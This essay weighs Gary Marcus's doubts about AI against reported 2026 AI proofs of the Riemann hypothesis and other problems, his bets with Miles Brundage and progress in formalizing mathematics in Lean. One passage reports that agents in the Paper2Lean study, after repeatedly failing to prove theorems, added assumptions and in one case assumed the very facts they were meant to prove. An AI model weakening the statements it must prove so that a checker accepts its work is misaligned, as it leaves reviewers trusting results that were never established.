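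After that, Alpöge says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his best example. Mathematicians had long since proved an analogue of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Stepanov, relies on multiplicity, meaning that a function can vanish several times at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed that for a sum over the primes up to *X*, the chain should be √*X* steps long, so that it grows with the problem. Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

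So a person chose the direction, and Claude then supplied at least one idea that astonished an expert. Marcus described months of joint work, but Alpöge's timeline for this proof runs from 6 October to 16 November, less than six weeks. The timeline begins with one of OpenAI's October results, so part of the starting point may also have come from an AI.

Marcus also wrote that, as far as he could tell, current AI could not have done it alone. Some evidence supports this. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis when asked, but had found a lesser new result along the way. The resulting paper, Claude (2026), lists Claude as its author and credits it with the argument and its verification. According to the paper, Jarred Sumner, a programmer at Anthropic, "posed the problem and guided the investigation". Three months later Claude succeeded while working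 with an expert in number theory. That fits Marcus's view, though the model may also have improved by then.

OpenAI's results seem to have needed less human help. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents as autonomous, although OpenAI's mathematicians directed them. Buckmaster's allegation complicates the comparison. If one prompt was enough, the model did nearly all the work, but if the prompt drew on his and Alpöge's method, people still supplied a key idea, though unwillingly. The Erdős counterexample is a clearer case because the model made the discovery. Mathematicians then found it in a long transcript of the model's reasoning and contributed a good deal to the exposition by rewriting it as a shorter proof.

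### What Lean did

Marcus described Lean as a "special-purpose symbolic AI solving system" and said the Riemann proof depended heavily on it. Lean could provide training data, help models search for a proof, or check the proof afterward. If models can't find proofs without Lean, Marcus has good reason to doubt that the achievement will transfer to fields that lack a similar tool.

The International Math Olympiad is a useful test of whether AI systems need Lean to do well. Google DeepMind's 2024 entry included AlphaProof, which works in Lean, and people had to translate the questions for it by hand. The entry scored 28 points, enough for silver. *AIs score top marks in mathematics* (Wilkins, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's 2025 systems both worked in ordinary language. OpenAI's Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math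 Olympiad*, said the company's model had "no tools or internet" during the exam. The questions change every year, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but working without Lean did not prevent a gold medal.

Research results also support this. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents reached a proposed solution before they formalized it. Another OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI says the proof was ready on 18 October and formalized in Lean the next day. Marcus's own post on the Erdős counterexample includes similar evidence in an email from the computer scientist Cal Newport. Newport thought the real technical news was that a model had succeeded by reasoning at length in words, without the "much more intricate scaffolding" of most existing tools.

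Lean may still have played a role in training. Google DeepMind said it trained its 2025 system on theorem-proving data, among other things, and OpenAI has disclosed too little for anyone to know.

The Riemann proof fits Marcus's argument better, because Alpöge released it only as Lean code. Nobody could have checked such a long proof by reading it, so without Lean there would have been little reason to believe it. But Marcus overstates the importance of mathlib. It contains a little over two million lines, and the Riemann proof is about eight times as long, although Alpöge thinks most of the proof will turn out to be unnecessary. In his statement, Alpöge also explains the proof through ideas from number theory and says that he and Claude "also formalized the arguments", which suggests the ideas did not come from Lean.

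Marcus's criticism of AI's reliability is better supported. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson observed that no AI result with a Lean certificate had so far needed a retraction, while several without one had. LLMs can evidently find deep proofs, but they also write wrong ones that people publish without noticing the errors.

### The argument over "neurosymbolic"

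Marcus's critics also objected to his vocabulary. The software entrepreneur Siqi Chen said that Marcus had relabelled formal verification, the checking of proofs by computer, as symbolic AI. Chen was partly right. Lean can fill in small steps automatically, but it does not decide which ideas to try, so "solving system" overstates what it does. But researchers have counted automated logic as part of AI since the 1950s, so Marcus did not invent that label.

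Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher who has worked at Google DeepMind, said that neural networks using symbolic tools fulfil an old connectionist idea. Connectionists hold that thought arises from networks of simple units, without built-in symbolic rules. In 1986 David Rumelhart and colleagues suggested that people manage formal reasoning partly by working with symbols outside their heads, as when they do long multiplication on paper. On this view, Claude using Lean is like a person doing that multiplication, because the network has learned to use helpful symbols outside itself.

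Marcus defines neuro-symbolic AI broadly enough to include an LLM that uses Lean. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, he and Vaishak Belle call the field a "broad church". Marcus and Lampinen can therefore both call the Riemann proof a success for their side, which makes it a poor test of their disagreement. The Olympiad medals are a better test because OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems without symbolic tools during the exam. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network needs a separate symbolic component to reason well.

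### Whether anyone has learned anything

Marcus called the Riemann proof "hardly elegant" because it was 250,000 pages long. That figure came from Alpöge's announcement, and Alpöge admitted the day after Marcus's post that it was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at about 60,000 pages, which is still far more than anyone will read.

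Many mathematicians share the complaint. Five days before the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a company could solve that problem in private and add almost nothing to mathematics. Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians told NPR that the solution wasn't teaching them much (Brumfiel 2026, *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*). In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that people should be able to understand and share a proof, so that in principle anyone can check it without trusting someone else. They think the AI proofs fail that standard.

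The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had spent much of her career trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture. She found OpenAI's proof so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. She also found that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the two codes she would have expected. So at least one of the October proofs was hard to read both because it was badly written and because it was new.

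Marcus remarked that the Riemann proof had brought no new concepts, but he limited this to what he had heard so far, which was sensible two days after the announcement. Yet Alpöge, in a statement Marcus links to, calls one of the two ideas behind the proof "new and shocking". Other mathematicians have yet to judge whether those ideas are useful elsewhere, though some have started. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes a talk at Cambridge that nearly overfilled the lecture theatre.

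Aaronson agrees that understanding is what counts. Mathematicians won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean, he wrote, until they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which will probably take years. But he had no patience with people who harped on the lack of practical uses for the October results. He expects mathematicians to do "all sorts of new things" with the ideas once they understand them, including some practical things. This prediction depends on people or AI systems interpreting the results. Still, a proof that nobody understands at first can become a good one later, so it is too early to call the results barren.

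### The comparison with Deep Blue

Marcus called Deep Blue's victory "an absolutely amazing use of brute force" that did not generalize to much else. The comparison is reasonable for Navier–Stokes, where OpenAI ran thousands of agents for days and, according to a figure Marcus cites, spent $22.5 million. It fits Riemann less well because, by Alpöge's account, the proof depended on a few surprising ideas, even if the write-up was enormous. The machines also differ in that IBM's Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use to write software and draft letters.

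A general-purpose model can still be much better at some things than others, so this doesn't show that skill at proofs will transfer. Marcus's other argument is that Anthropic's share price barely moved, but that doesn't rule out transfer, because investors were estimating profits and there is little money in number theory. Sébastien Krier of Google DeepMind, whom Marcus quotes, made the same commercial point without drawing any conclusion about what AI can do.

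Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, agrees with Marcus that AI succeeded here because proofs can be checked, but he drew nearly the opposite lesson. Marcus takes this as a reason to expect little in other fields, since most have nothing like Lean. Yudkowsky wrote that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and he worries that this includes AI research itself. Researchers can test whether a new training method improves a model's scores, and although this costs far more than checking a proof, AI companies already pay for such experiments every day.

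## How Marcus's predictions and bets have fared

Marcus has made dated predictions based on his doubts about AI, and has sometimes bet money on them. In 2022 he predicted that AI would still be unable to formalize arbitrary published proofs in 2029, which already looks likely to be wrong. Even if he is wrong about proofs, he could still win his main bet, which runs to the end of 2027 and also covers novels, screenplays and scientific discoveries.

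### Five tasks for 2029

When Elon Musk said in 2022 that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the offer and other experts raised the total to $500,000, but Musk did not respond, according to Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Marcus had drawn up five tasks with Ernest Davis, and a system would need to manage at least three of them to count as AGI:

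1. Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
4. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by talking to a non-expert, without just gluing existing libraries together.
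5. Take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a form that a computer can check.

The fifth is the closest to science and has by far the most evidence. Marcus predicted that AI would not be able to do it "in 2029", which could mean the start or the end of the year. The Manifold prediction market question *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* uses the end of the year and loosens "arbitrary" to at least 75% of the proofs that appear in a large online archive that year. Even before the results of 2026, traders there put the chance that AI would pass at 83%.

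The coding task is harder to score because automatic checks can rarely show that ordinary software has no bugs. AI systems have now written millions of lines of certified Lean code, but Marcus's task starts from whatever description a non-expert can give, rather than from the single precise goal of a proof.

Marcus reportedly made another bet with the AI researcher Christian Szegedy in October 2022, which Szegedy raised again in October 2026. Its terms are unclear, so it can't count for or against Marcus.

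### The bet with Miles Brundage

Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024 and expected much faster progress than Marcus did. That December the two men agreed on ten tasks, which Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out in full. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. (Each has promised to donate his stake whoever wins, so the bet really decides who picks the charities.)

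Four of the tasks come from the 2022 list. Marcus and Brundage dropped the cooking task because they didn't want the bet to depend on advances in robotics, and they added six new tasks. Three of these are to write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without made-up facts, to learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and to write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases. The other three are to produce, with "little or no human involvement", Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays, and "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries".

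A panel of judges with broad discretion will decide whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost. The suggested limit per task is $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Some tailoring is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

The threshold of eight favours Marcus. He and Brundage describe four of the tasks as pushing the limits of the most capable people: the books, the screenplays, the discoveries and the formalization of proofs. Even if AI does the other six, Brundage still needs two of these four, so formalization alone would not be enough.

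This helps to explain the seemingly conflicting forecasts on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, from January 2025. Forecasters put a 96% chance on AI managing at least three of Marcus's proposed achievements before 2030, and 90% on it formalizing proofs, but gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning the bet.

On 2 September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He made the remark in passing, without discussing the individual tasks. The judges have not ruled on any of them.

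The next day, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose ARC-AGI-3 scores are directly relevant to the video-game task. The scores made "approximately zero" harder to defend, but they don't show that Astra could master almost any new game on the market, because the test's games are small and turn-based.

### Twenty papers out of twenty

The tenth task repeats the 2022 wording about arbitrary proofs, but a footnote narrows it. The mathematician Daniel Litt had raised concerns about the challenge and discussed how to fix it with Davis, who first framed it. Under the clarified version, the judges would test a system on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and it would have to formalize all of them. The papers may quote only results already in formal libraries, or results that a system can trace back to those libraries by reading a limited number of extra pages. Marcus and Brundage left the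 page limit to be announced.

Marcus's estimate of zero for this task was reasonable when he made it. *Beyond the Library* (June 2026) described a system that had formalized the main theorems of seven research papers, but for five of them it had to take well-known outside theorems as unproved axioms.

Progress since then has been very fast. In October the mathematician Scott Armstrong (2026) wrote in *Autoformalization is now very easy* that formalizing research papers had gone from "possible" to "easy" in six months. In two or three weeks, he and his collaborators had formalized several major results, including a 145-page paper of his own, which took about 36 hours to formalize. He does this with ordinary $200 subscriptions. One AI agent maps the proof as a graph of statements that depend on each other. The most important statements are then frozen so that no agent can quietly change them.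 Cheap models write most of the code and get about 80% of it right, and better models repair the rest.

By 20 November, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor had written *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*. It provides prompts that they say can formalize any paper of less than 150 pages that relies on nothing outside mathlib, which is close to what the clarified task requires.

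AI systems have also formalized some of the longest proofs in mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how Claude agents formalized the theorem's proof in 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from a person. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalize the same theorem by more traditional means, called it "a big step towards automatic formalization of the modern mathematical literature". In October the company Axiom finished formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages. Its agents took 24 days, and engineers and mathematicians directed them.

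Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) also reports 34 noteworthy places where the formalization had to depart from the published record. This complicates testing a system on "arbitrary" proofs, since some published proofs are faulty and the system has to correct them before it can formalize them.

A week later Axiom released a Lean version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry (Axiom, *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*). The bet lets papers quote anything in an existing library, so each release like this makes more papers eligible and the task easier.

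But people chose all of these projects and kept working until they succeeded. The bet requires a perfect score on 20 papers that somebody else picks. *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published test, and it also used 20 papers. Its agents extract every definition and theorem from a paper, write each as a Lean statement, compare it with the original, and then try to prove it. All 20 papers became complete Lean projects with no gaps in the proofs.

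Four experts then compared the Lean statements with the papers and judged 473 of 494 to be faithful. The 21 failures were spread over seven papers, so the system got 13 of the 20 papers completely right.

A proof can pass Lean and still fail in this way because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement it was given, not that the statement matches the paper's claim. In Paper2Lean, agents that repeatedly failed to prove a theorem could add a missing assumption to it. Sometimes that was legitimate because the paper had made the assumption elsewhere, but in one example that the experts rejected, the agents had assumed the key facts they were supposed to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem does not have this problem because its statement is a single line that mathlib already contained.

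A score of 13 out of 20 is far short of the 20 out of 20 that the bet requires. If a system has an independent probability *p* of getting each paper right, its probability of getting all 20 right is *p*²⁰. At 65% per paper, that is about 1 in 5,500. A system would need about 96.6% per paper to have an even chance of getting all 20.

Other tests also suggest that the best systems had not reached that level by the autumn. *AIProver* (Ganesh, 2026) describes a tool that raised the share of theorems Anthropic's Claude Code formalized correctly from 41.9% to 79.8%, which still leaves about one in five wrong. Those theorems came from formal libraries and a textbook, so the figure may not apply to research papers.

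Bai and colleagues' papers were all about optimization, and the team first built a library of background results for them, whereas the bet requires different areas. That may matter less than it seems. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) compared leading models on 341 tasks from advanced mathematics and found that success depended less on the area than on whether a model could build the definitions and intermediate results that the library lacked. The bet's clarified terms limit how much of that work is needed.

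Google DeepMind has since done this on a much larger scale. In December it released Lean versions of about 28,000 papers, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026). The system recorded disproving a key claim in 1,109 of them. Some of these papers may still be correct, because the system may have mistranslated the claim. According to the project's website, *Formal Papers*, people still need to verify whether the statements match the papers.

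The bet restricts human involvement for the books, screenplays and discoveries, with a suggested limit that includes ten person-weeks of work, but it sets no restriction for formalization. The judges may therefore have to decide how much human checking to allow. Bai and colleagues' experts went on to correct all 21 bad statements, so AI and people together have already produced 20 sound formalizations, though only in one field. If the AI has to work alone, no published result comes close to 20 out of 20. But Bai and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Terra, an older model than GPT-6 Astra, and the bet still has a year left. Marcus will probably lose on this task, and the 2022 prediction gives AI two more years.

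### Nobel-caliber discoveries

The ninth task may well decide the bet, and the 2026 proofs are the obvious candidates. The wording is "Nobel-caliber", so excluding a solution to a Millennium problem just because mathematics has no Nobel Prize would be unreasonable.

Human involvement is a bigger obstacle. It rules out the Riemann proof, which Alpöge guided, and perhaps the Navier–Stokes proof, if Buckmaster's allegation is true. The Navier–Stokes proof also cost a reported $22.5 million, more than twenty times the limit that Marcus and Brundage suggested. The judges don't have to apply that limit strictly, and the same work might be far cheaper by the end of 2027.

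The remaining requirement, "paradigm-shifting", is the hardest to judge quickly. Solving a famous problem doesn't necessarily change how anyone works, and mathematicians are only beginning to digest these proofs. Brundage can't yet claim this task, but it is no longer absurd to think he might by the deadline. A discovery in biology or physics would make a stronger case than another theorem, since nobody could object that mathematics isn't science.

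### What a checker changes

Marcus expected Astra to do best in verifiable domains. The formalization results give an unusually clear example of why that might be. In Paper2Lean, the same agents worked on the same papers to produce both proofs, which a computer can check, and formal statements, which people have to check. Every proof passed Lean, but 4% of the statements failed human review.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the agents could keep trying until Lean accepted a proof, while only another AI model checked the statements. But that is the advantage Marcus has in mind. An error rate of 4% is also fairly low, so the example suggests that AI does worse at work that Lean can't check, but not that it is hopeless at it.

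In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, compared 18 months of progress with what people had predicted. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. AI also improved at competitive programming much faster than he had forecast. However, most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

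This evidence is weaker than it looks. Researchers mostly build benchmarks in areas where they can check answers, so surprising scores will appear in those areas. New technology also usually takes years to show up in economic statistics. Neither finding is much evidence about whether AI can do good research in a biology laboratory.

### Marcus and other forecasters

Marcus's clearest miss, which was not part of either bet, came in July 2025, when he and Davis dismissed Eric Schmidt's forecast of world-class AI mathematicians within a year as "pure fantasy". Given the results of May to September 2026, Schmidt was at most a few months early, and Todd counts him among the few people who predicted this.

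Like Marcus, nearly everyone else underestimated AI progress. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve something like a Millennium problem was about 2054. Todd himself estimated a 7% chance that it would happen by December 2027. Superforecasters underestimated recent progress more than AI experts did. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly.

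Marcus erred in the same direction as most others, but he was more certain than he should have been. The phrase "pure fantasy" leaves no room for being wrong, whereas a forecast of 7% does. By comparison, Litt, whose concerns led to the narrower version of the formalization task, had bet that AI would not write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that he had conceded by August 2026.

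In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, a reply to a journalist who had attacked AI sceptics, Marcus also said he would "bet a lot" that returns on LLMs were diminishing "now or very soon". Todd finds that progress since 2024 has followed a faster trend than before. Marcus could answer that he meant the returns from adding data and computing power, and that much of the progress came from other sources. Todd does credit reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software around the models, but he also lists pretraining, the original kind of scaling, among the things that have kept working.

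In the same post, Marcus defends his record against a long-standing complaint that later models fix the flaws he points out. He argued about this with the blogger Scott Alexander in 2022. Marcus answers that a model can get a published example right without overcoming the general weakness behind it, especially since the example has probably entered the training data by then. He said that none of the weaknesses he and Davis had identified in GPT-3, including those in causal, physical and mathematical reasoning, had been "remotely robustly solved".

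The distinction is sound, and it explains why a corrected chess move or river-crossing puzzle proves little. But the defence no longer works for mathematics, because AI has now produced hundreds of proofs of open problems, which nobody could have put into the training data.

Marcus was more accurate about GPT-5. In August 2025 he called the new model overdue and overhyped, and noted that it still broke the rules of chess (Marcus, 2025, *GPT-5*). Some of his regular critics conceded that he had been right. He said the prediction he had got "most deeply wrong" was that OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for something truly remarkable. He also repeated his argument that LLMs cannot generalize broadly, but gave no date or test for it. Nine months later an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture.
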